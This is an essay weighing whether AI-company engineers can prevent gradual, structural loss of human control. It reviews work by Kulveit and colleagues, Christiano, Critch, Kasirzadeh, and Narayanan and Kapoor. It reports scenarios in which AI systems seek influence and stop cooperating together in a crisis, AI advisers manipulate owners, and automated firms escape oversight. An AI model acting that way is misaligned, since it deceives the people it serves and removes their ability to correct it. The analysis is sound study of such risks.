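# Can engineers at AI companies prevent slow, systemic existential risks?

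## The claim, the risks it concerns and the argument for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if people rebuild afterwards. An existential catastrophe also need not kill anyone. If everyone lived on, fed and housed, but no human being could ever again change how society runs, humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

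Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to an existential catastrophe through a slow process they call gradual disempowerment. More familiar scenarios involve a single event, such as a system escaping its operators or a terrorist using one to design a virus. In gradual disempowerment, firms, ministries, armies and households adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than the person who did the job before. Each adoption makes sense to whoever decides on it, and no system fails. After some decades, people discover that they no longer run their economies or their governments and cannot regain control.

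The claim is that neither engineers at AI companies nor the companies' own safety work can prevent slow, systemic existential risks, because the causes lie outside their control. The companies are those that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The engineers are their technical employees who do not set company policy, including full-time safety researchers. Much of the safety researchers' work is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment might not help with these risks, because a bank's AI system that does exactly what the bank wants still replaces the loan officer.

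### Systemic, structural, accumulative, gradual

Four adjectives turn up in writing about the slow route, often as if they were synonyms. They answer different questions.

A risk is "systemic" if it arises from the widespread use of AI and the way those uses interact. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes one such risk. Applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can appear in all these sectors at once, and could do so in an afternoon.

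A risk is structural when it comes from the incentives and conditions people face, so that changing one actor's behaviour barely reduces it. Suppose that AI makes nuclear submarines easier to track. Every nuclear power then has reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so to strike early in a crisis. If one country had a calmer leader, the submarines would still be easy to track. This risk, too, could end in a sudden war.

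Accumulative existential risks arise when many losses, each small enough to live with, add up to one too large to live with. Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted them with "decisive" risks in a 2024 paper that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study that illustrates what might accumulate. After several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without the AI. One clinic can cope with that, but the same loss across every profession that might one day have to check an AI system, or do without it, would be far more serious. One study of clinicians is no evidence that such a general loss is under way.

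"Gradual" describes only the speed of a risk. If a dictator uses AI surveillance to extend his power over thirty years, the danger is gradual, but it comes largely from him, and removing him early might end it.

The slow loss of control that concerns engineers here would be all four at once, which is probably why writers don't keep the terms distinct. Justin's Effective Altruism Forum post *What we're missing* defines structural risks by "an accumulation of events". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses "structural" for AI's broader impact on society, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. Bengio and colleagues class AI's effects on jobs as "systemic".

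The word "systemic" can also mislead because European law gives it another meaning. For Bengio and colleagues, systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and they group these risks under labour markets and human autonomy. The EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, security or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale.

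The two senses overlap, since the legal one includes harm to society as a whole. But the legal sense starts from what a model can do, while the other starts from how many people use it and for what. If ten thousand firms replaced their clerks with an average model from last year, that might create a systemic risk in the other sense but not in the legal one. So a company can honestly report that it manages systemic risk without meaning the slow kind.

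The slow route also fits well with what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions of society. Their section on loss of control leaves this out and covers only the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

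In 2019 analysts mostly classified AI risks as either misuse or accidents. Misuse meant using AI for a bad end, such as faking a video or arming a drone. An accident meant that a system did something its makers had not intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a long causal chain. An analyst who thinks about misuse asks how to deter or disarm a malicious person, while one who thinks about accidents asks how to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Both look for a single agent who would have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently.

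The structural perspective assumes that in many situations no single agent could change the level of risk much by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive fears into a general war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The example helps explain how a technology could contribute to a catastrophe without malfunction or misuse, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

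Railways changed the situation that statesmen faced, but a situation can also shape a technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to their essay, investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive with their progress, because he was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More engineers, or more skilled ones, might have helped, but the pressure from the market and from their own careers would have remained.

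The Uber case supports the claim about engineers less than it seems to. Incentives explain why the engineers switched off the brake, but the engineers may still have had a choice, and the victim might have lived if they had left it on. So particular people may be able to prevent a harm even when its causes are structural. It is much harder to identify such people in the railway case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote only of "many situations", so one has to check whether a given risk is among them.

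*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, supports this caution. It treats "structural" as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a fixed list of risks. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk and how far a change in incentives would lower it. The post does allow that some scenarios involve no malice or incompetence. In one of its examples, competent people slowly hand over control to increasingly advanced systems because they cannot otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) has since examined the structural dynamics of AI risk at greater length.

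In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) argues that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse excuses the people responsible. "Accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable when those people should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. The post attributes the large majority of existential risk from AI to ordinary selfishness, since most people will accept some existential risk in exchange for a large personal benefit. Without regulation, Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and leave others to bear the harm, as happens with any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. The post compares the problem to climate change.

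Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people do assign blame for accidents. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought the word "structural" was the one that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push developers towards less caution. Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended the division on other grounds, arguing that newcomers to the subject need some way to distinguish disasters that developers intended from those they did not.

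Krueger and Shah both seem to be right about how the words work. An engineer can use "accident" to blame bad luck, or "structural" to claim helplessness. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* proposes a finer scale from the law, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Much of the ordinary adoption of AI would probably fall in the middle. But the scale measures blame, not whether engineers are able to prevent these risks.

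### What it takes to be positioned to mitigate a risk

A person or organisation is positioned to mitigate a risk if it has an available action that would substantially lower the risk, knows enough to choose that action, and has the authority to take it.

The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, passed two of the tests and failed the third. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, surveyed NASA engineers and reported that they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The engineers knew of the danger, and the obvious action was to postpone the launch. But the authority to postpone it lay with institutions whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, and those institutions failed. The Uber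 engineers, if Zwetsloot and Dafoe have the story right, passed all three tests because they could also take the necessary action themselves.

An engineer who worries about slow loss of control seems worse placed than Boisjoly, who could point to a part and a launch date. When the harm would come from millions of decisions by customers over decades, there is no launch to postpone, and it is hard to know which decisions matter. So the engineer has trouble with the first test, even before the question of authority.

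An engineer's efforts can fail the tests and still have value. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a permanent loss of control is 10%, and one engineer's life's work lowers it to 9.999%. She has neither prevented the loss of control nor substantially reduced its probability. But with 8 billion people alive, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points is worth as much, in expectation, as securing the future of 80,000 of them, and many people would consider that a worthwhile career. So quite possibly she ought to try, even though she can reduce the risk only a little.

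Experts on AI risk also distinguish responsibility for a risk from the ability to prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel answers over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For most risks, the 272 experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper likens this to product liability, which holds those closest to the design choices accountable. But it also calls voluntary action by developers insufficient on its own, and the experts named race pressures among the conditions that enable the most severe risks. The panel was judging who should be responsible for AI risks in general, so its answers do not show how much developers could do about a slow one.

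### The argument in numbered steps

The case for the claim runs as follows.

- **(1)** Humanity could permanently lose control of its future through the ordinary adoption of AI.
- **(2)** To be positioned to mitigate a risk is to have an action that would substantially lower it, and the knowledge and authority to take that action.
- **(3)** Engineers at AI companies, alone or together, have no such action against the risk in (1).
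- **(4)** No single AI company has one either, because **(4a)** its safety work changes models, while the risk comes from their use, and **(4b)** rivals replace what it withholds.
- **Conclusion:** Prevention depends on bodies that can change the conditions for everyone.

Premise (1) is only that the slow route is possible. Someone who expects people to notice what they are giving up and take it back in time will reject this premise, and the other premises then don't apply to anything. The likelihood of the slow route doesn't affect the argument's logic, but it greatly affects how much anyone should care.

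Premise (2) is a definition, so no evidence could refute it. But two people might agree on every fact about what engineers can do and still disagree about (3), because one of them counts a small reduction as "substantial" and the other does not. The words "alone or together" also mean that evidence about lone engineers cannot establish (3), since the departure of a company's whole research staff might stop its work even though a single resignation would only inconvenience it.

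A company can respond to a risk by building its models differently, which premise (4a) covers, or by withholding them, which (4b) covers. The argument needs both premises. Even if rivals replaced everything a company withheld, the company might still do good by designing models that leave people's skills and judgement intact. And even if safety work had no effect on how people use models, the company might still refuse to sell them for certain purposes. Neither premise is obviously true. The design of a product affects how people use it, which counts against a strict reading of (4a). Rivals may replace a withheld model late or only in part, which would weaken (4b).

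There is also a gap between (4) and the conclusion, because (4) covers each company acting on its own but not several acting together. If all the leading developers made a binding agreement, they would change the conditions for everyone. Counting such an agreement as one of the "bodies" in the conclusion closes the gap, but then the conclusion no longer points to governments in particular. The conclusion also covers only what prevention would depend on, if it is possible, and does not imply that it would succeed.

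People who accept the argument may slide from there to a further claim, which needs its own number and its own evidence:

- **(5)** Bodies that can change the conditions for everyone exist, and they would act.

Nothing in (1) to (4) supports (5), because engineers' inability to prevent these risks would be no reason to think that governments can. *Big Bang, Low Bar* observed in 2023 that the Challenger engineers at least had institutions to report to, whereas AI did not yet have adequate ones, so responsibility had to fall more broadly in the meantime. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were hopeful about collective action but did not think it easy. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change incentives through regulation and liability, though regulators often lack the resources and competence. No overarching authority can do the same between countries. States would have to agree on a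 definition of the problem and on limits, find technical means to monitor compliance, and have the political means to punish violations.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases where nations managed it, "at least for a while". The United States left the missile treaty in 2002. If (1) to (4) are true and (5) is false, then nobody is in a position to mitigate the risk, and the small reductions that engineers can make may be the best available.

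## How human control could be lost without any system failing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of premise (1), that ordinary adoption of AI could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its future. It starts by observing that economies and governments, despite their faults, mostly give people something close to what they want, and tries to explain why.

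### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately influence institutions by voting governments out, boycotting companies and going on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may matter more. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to keep them healthy enough to work and willing to turn up. A king who wants an army has to find men who will fight for him. Nobody has ever seen a large society whose rulers and owners could do without most of the population, so it is hard to judge how much of the treatment people now expect depends on their being needed.

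If AI can do people's work, employers no longer need them. People also have less power to influence companies deliberately, because a strike has little force when AI can replace the strikers, and a boycott by people without incomes costs a company almost nothing.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of GDP. So people do most of the producing and most of the buying. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the buyer earns one too. If an AI system took over the buyer's job, the café might stay open, but the buyer would have no wages to spend there.

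People who lost jobs to earlier machines found other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could because those machines did only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and why. An AI system that could do both would leave that person with no related task to move to. Most of the argument depends on the assumption that AI will eventually match people at nearly all mental work.

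Firms would have several reasons to replace people with AI systems. A company that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments may move faster than one that waits for a manager. Training an accountant takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but nothing comparable for software. Expecting automation can also help bring it about. If students expect AI to read X-rays, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and a hospital that expects the same will offer fewer training places. Ten years later, the hospital would need the AI because it could not find enough radiologists.

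Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment would feel like a disaster to the people living through it, and even its early signs might be encouraging. In the paper's simple model, inspired by work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

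The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues offer one early example, the moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, so a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through public text. But people did most of the posting and writing, and the harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so Sydney is weak evidence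 that a culture could stop depending on people.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even dictators depend on people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse orders. An automated police force might never refuse, and with good enough surveillance it could stop a protest before it began.

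Some states already depend less than others on their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources. Such a government can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, while citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen if a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies.

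The three domains might keep each other in check, for instance if the state regulated companies that had grown too powerful, but they can also influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gained from replacing workers would have the same motive and more money, and each success would leave workers with less to spend on resisting the next one. Relying on the state to make up for lost wages would also make people more dependent on it as their influence over it weakens.

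No AI system in this account has to scheme or malfunction. But the account is an argument from incentives, with no measurements of its own. Kulveit and colleagues published a version of it as a position paper in the proceedings of a 2025 machine-learning conference.

### A worked example: who pays for the state

A hypothetical country illustrates how the change could look from inside. Its government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on company profits. Each year, firms shift 10% of the remaining paid human work to AI systems. The remaining workers earn the same as before and pay the same tax rate, so wage tax revenue falls, and the treasury collects just enough more from growing profits to keep the total at 100.

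After *t* years, workers supply 60 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> units, which is 54 after one year, about 35 after five and about 21 after ten. Throughout this time, schools and hospitals have had the same budget, no firm has broken the law, and every AI system has worked as instructed.

Over the ten years, the government comes to have less to lose if workers stop cooperating. A general strike would threaten 60% of its revenue at the start but 21% at the end, and the automated companies that pay the rest could carry on working. The largest annual fall, of six units, comes in the first year, when workers have the most influence and the least reason to worry. By the tenth year, the annual fall is little more than two units.

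A fixed rate of 10% leaves out the claim that each loss speeds up the next. Suppose that workers lose political weight as they pay less, so that replacement accelerates by one percentage point a year, from 10% in the first year to 19% in the tenth. Workers would then supply about 12 units after ten years instead of 21. If the rate instead stayed at 10% for three years and alarmed voters then forced it down to 5%, workers would still supply about 31 units after ten years. Much of the disagreement over premise (1) is about whether replacement is more likely to speed up like this or to be slowed by voters.

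Even if wage taxes fell to zero, that would not prove that people had lost control. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has drawn a large income from oil for decades and is still a democracy. Both cases count against a simple rule that whoever funds a government controls it. One could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that its soldiers, judges and tax collectors are still humans who live among the people they govern. That reply is reasonable, but it means that people would lose control only if most of their other ties to government failed too.

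### Other accounts of a slow loss of control

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told an earlier version of the story in *What failure looks like* (2019), which begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning greatly improves people's ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and helps less with the others.

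In Christiano's scenario, institutions would get better at hitting targets that only stand in for what people want. Police forces would reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing the complaints. Companies would increase profits, at first by pleasing customers and eventually by manipulating them. People would notice and correct the targets for a while, until society became too complicated for them to do so by unaided reasoning. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

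In the post's second part, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so serves their interests. Then, during a war or a natural disaster, many of them stop cooperating at once, and people cannot recover. One reader complained that such stories mislead people into picturing a future without robot armies, even though control of military force would decide the outcome.

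Christiano's account supports the claim about engineers less than it first appears to. He presents both parts as what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. A police system that hides complaints may follow its instructions exactly, but nobody wanted it to hide them, so it is misaligned in the sense that applies to AI companies' work. Solving alignment would have removed much of the problem, so engineers could have addressed its causes.

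Two years later, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described a loss of control that depends more on competition. In its scenario, software that helps managers becomes good enough to do their jobs. Companies that use it heavily pull ahead, and the others copy them or fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. The workers leave with generous pay-offs, and goods become very cheap. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and competition law offers little help because it targets harm to consumers, and prices are low. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies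 then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep up. Every version ends the same way, because competitive pressure remains whichever company or system takes each step. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one person. Likewise, aligning or closing a single company might not prevent the production web. This is close to premise (4) of the argument about engineers. But Critch chose how each version ends, so the stories explain what it would mean for a process to be robust without showing that the real economy is robust.

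Christiano and other readers asked why the owners would put up with it, since an AI system that served its company's shareholders would pass the profits on to them and would not let them run out of air. Critch answered that a board might hold regular meetings with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course, but cut them back because they slow the company down, even while wishing that every other board would stop cutting back theirs. Christiano considered a system plainly misaligned if it kept its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want. Critch saw a bargaining problem between companies. So the production web involves a failed system on Christiano's reading but not on Critch's.

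In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) emphasises accumulated damage more than replacement. The damage weakens society until one shock causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called MISTER, short for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

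No single actor causes the slow build-up in MISTER, but the scenario ends with an attack, so it is only partly non-dramatic. Protecting the power grids, which is ordinary security engineering, could prevent the catastrophe even if nobody addressed the loss of trust. Kasirzadeh argues that a healthier society might have survived the same blackout, but she doesn't show that the weakened one could never rebuild.

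Of these accounts, only the one by Kulveit and colleagues fully fits premise (1), because in it no system fails its users and no event brings about the end.

### Could people take control back?

People have rebuilt societies after past collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble now spreads fast, but economies largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

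Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that regimes that ruined their own people fell partly because they eventually ran short of workers and soldiers, and that a state and an economy run on machines would not have that weakness. But this holds only if machines do nearly everything, including repairing power stations and making computer chips. As long as people do some of those jobs, they keep some of the leverage that earlier populations had.

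Company owners are another possible safeguard, since they could tell the AI systems to stop even if workers lose their influence, but ownership does not guarantee power when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost it to other people, so the example gives no reason to think that power can pass to nobody at all.

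Owners could also lose control by delegating too much, since markets might become too fast or complicated for them to follow. In Christiano's story, rich investors try to use their money to change the world, and their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Dishonest advisers would again be a failure of alignment. If the advisers were honest, the owners would probably stay in charge, and a small number of very rich people would rule. If everyone else permanently lost any chance to change this, many people would call it an existential catastrophe. But identifiable people at the top could still choose differently, so it would be more like the dictator with his surveillance cameras than the avalanche in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison.

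Voters and the law are a third safeguard. In the discussion of Critch's post, one reader argued that a handful of powerful governments could impose limits on everyone else, and that they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders of what was coming. Critch replied that humans might lose control in steps each too small to prompt a summit. The reader's argument seems strong against an outcome in which everyone dies, since no president wants that. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, because leaders might not object much to voters having slightly less influence next year.

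### Slow adoption and the case for "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform the economy but deny that people will lose control of it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. New methods can appear quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories benefited only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and learned to hire and train people differently.

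Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, from the medical software company Epic, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

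Slow adoption is consistent with a theory about slow change. If firms in the invented country replaced 3% of the remaining human work each year instead of 10%, workers would still end up paying only about 21 units of tax, but after 35 years rather than ten. The extra time would be valuable because it covers several elections and most of a working life, though people might not use it.

A stronger objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that human work will not run out. Once machines do a task, it becomes cheap, and people turn to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that don't exist today. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines. Businesses would want this oversight because uncontrolled AI makes expensive mistakes. If they are right, firms could replace 10%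 of existing human work in a year without reducing the total, and the invented country's figures would not change.

Whether they are right depends on whether a person working with AI will keep achieving more than AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect that advantage to disappear in almost every field, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will last in most of them. Neither paper can settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, which they say would be like trying to foresee computers at the start of the industrial revolution. That is a sensible limit for a forecast, but premise (1) is about what might happen eventually.

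Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve every decision usually fails, because the person starts approving without checking or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which would keep people in control while taking less of their time. They don't cover military AI, although the replacement of human soldiers and police is one of the most important steps in Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people could lose control of the state.

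They also contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell which product failed, and the company suffers for it. Cruise, whose self-driving cars had a worse safety record than Waymo's, lost its licence and fell behind. Researchers still argue about what causes the harm when social media feeds damage society, and regulators have been slow to act. A slow loss of human influence would be much more like the social media case.

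They expect AI to make inequality, surveillance, concentration of power and democratic decline worse as people and organisations use it to pursue their own interests. They take these risks more seriously than an AI takeover but judge them "unlikely to be existential". They give little argument for that judgement, and their essay is meant to describe a worldview rather than prove a thesis. Premise (1) therefore remains possible, though the essay gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be fast.

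### Evidence so far

A theory of this kind is hard to test. Falling wages fit it, but so do rising wages, because wages may rise before they collapse. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. That may be so, but a realistic theory still has to rule something out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that could help, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The theory would be less credible if these measures rose substantially and governments remained as accountable to their citizens as before.

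Estimates of the probability can't replace the missing data, because they are individual researchers' judgements and those differ widely. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Most of that probability fell between 2030 and 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have thought about many of the same questions, hold a very different view.

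Figures on work and adoption are easier to find. Labour's share of American GDP stayed steady through electrification, mass car ownership and the arrival of computers. This fits the view that AI will be another ordinary technology, but also the view that AI will be the first to break the pattern because earlier machines could not do most mental work.

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely. According to the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption therefore looks much greater when measured by the number of users than by hours of use. The study is also more than two years old, and a firm can use AI in most of its offices without letting it decide anything important.

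In realistic tests with professionals, AI has generally given them modest help rather than replacing them, Narayanan and Kapoor report, although copywriters and translators have lost many jobs. Employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI is harder to interpret. If companies stop hiring junior programmers, the cause may be AI, high interest rates, or overhiring a few years earlier.

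None of this shows a trend towards an existential catastrophe. Job losses would be a first step at most, and a country could automate half its offices while people kept full control of its elections, courts and army. To find the later steps, researchers would have to study places where AI had already taken over much of the work, and check whether companies and governments there paid less attention to people and whether people who tried to reverse this had failed.

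## What engineers can change, alone or together

Even if people could lose control of their future simply by adopting AI, the engineers who build it might be able to prevent that. Premise (3) of the argument is that they can't, alone or together.

Engineers clearly can change some things. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. Some worried about a bug, others about a feature, a whole product or the purpose of the organisation. The broader the concern, the harder it was to resolve. The respondents chose to take part, and only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, so the study can't show how common such experiences are at AI companies. It is most useful for its detail on what happened when people objected.

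### From a bug to a business model

The most ordinary thing engineers can change is the design of the product. One interviewee found a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company investigated at once because recent accidents had made everybody nervous about cranes. He later worked on software that rounded off the locations of houses, which would have led an insurer to refuse some owners flood cover. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client wasn't interested, his manager threatened to fire him, and he left.

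*Ethics in the Software Development Process*, a 2020 paper, explains that engineers can influence the decisions that people higher up have left open. For example, a team told to keep birds off a property can weigh the ethics of different methods, but somebody else has already decided to keep the birds away.

Engineers can also design systems to restrict what customers do with them. Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, suggests building in technical limits that detect and block certain uses, which would make harm rarer even if a determined user could get round them. Such limits work best when the harmful use differs from what the customer is paying for. A model can refuse to help someone make a poison, for example, but it's hard to see what it would refuse when a firm wants its invoices processed without clerks.

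An engineer who objects internally can change a whole project by finding a reason that managers care about. A machine-learning researcher worried that software for picking a face out of a crowd would serve surveillance. He argued that his team was too small for that task, and so moved it to the easier and safer one of checking whether two photographs show the same person. An engineer who wants her company to sell less automation would struggle to find such an argument.

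Engineers can sometimes delay a release by refusing to work on it. A man working on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might harm patients and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered. More often, refusing only removes that engineer from the work. One respondent moved to another project, and the original project continued. Other respondents deliberately worked badly or pretended to finish.

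Resigning can also fail to stop a project, because the company can hire someone else. One contractor turned down work he thought unethical, saw the company hire a replacement, and concluded that he should have taken the contract and done a bad job. But two interviewees thought their departures had ended projects, one because nobody else on the team could do the work and the other because the client lost confidence. How much an engineer can achieve by leaving seems to depend mainly on how hard she is to replace.

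Few of these levers work when an engineer objects to the business itself. An interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company. Only three of the 115 respondents mentioned people losing their jobs to software. An engineer who worries about job losses across the economy has even less recourse, because even a founder who agreed with her could close only one company.

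Many engineers also don't use the influence they have. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of 421 developers regretted the social impact of something they had worked on for their current employer. Most said they would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position. Widder and colleagues' respondents gave reasons for not acting that are familiar in any trade, such as children, debts and visas that depend on having a job.

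### Telling outsiders

An engineer who can't persuade her employer can go to regulators, legislators or the press. This option can have the widest effect, since a disclosure might lead to a law that binds every company, but she can also lose a great deal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

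That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks the signers feared did not involve breaking the law.

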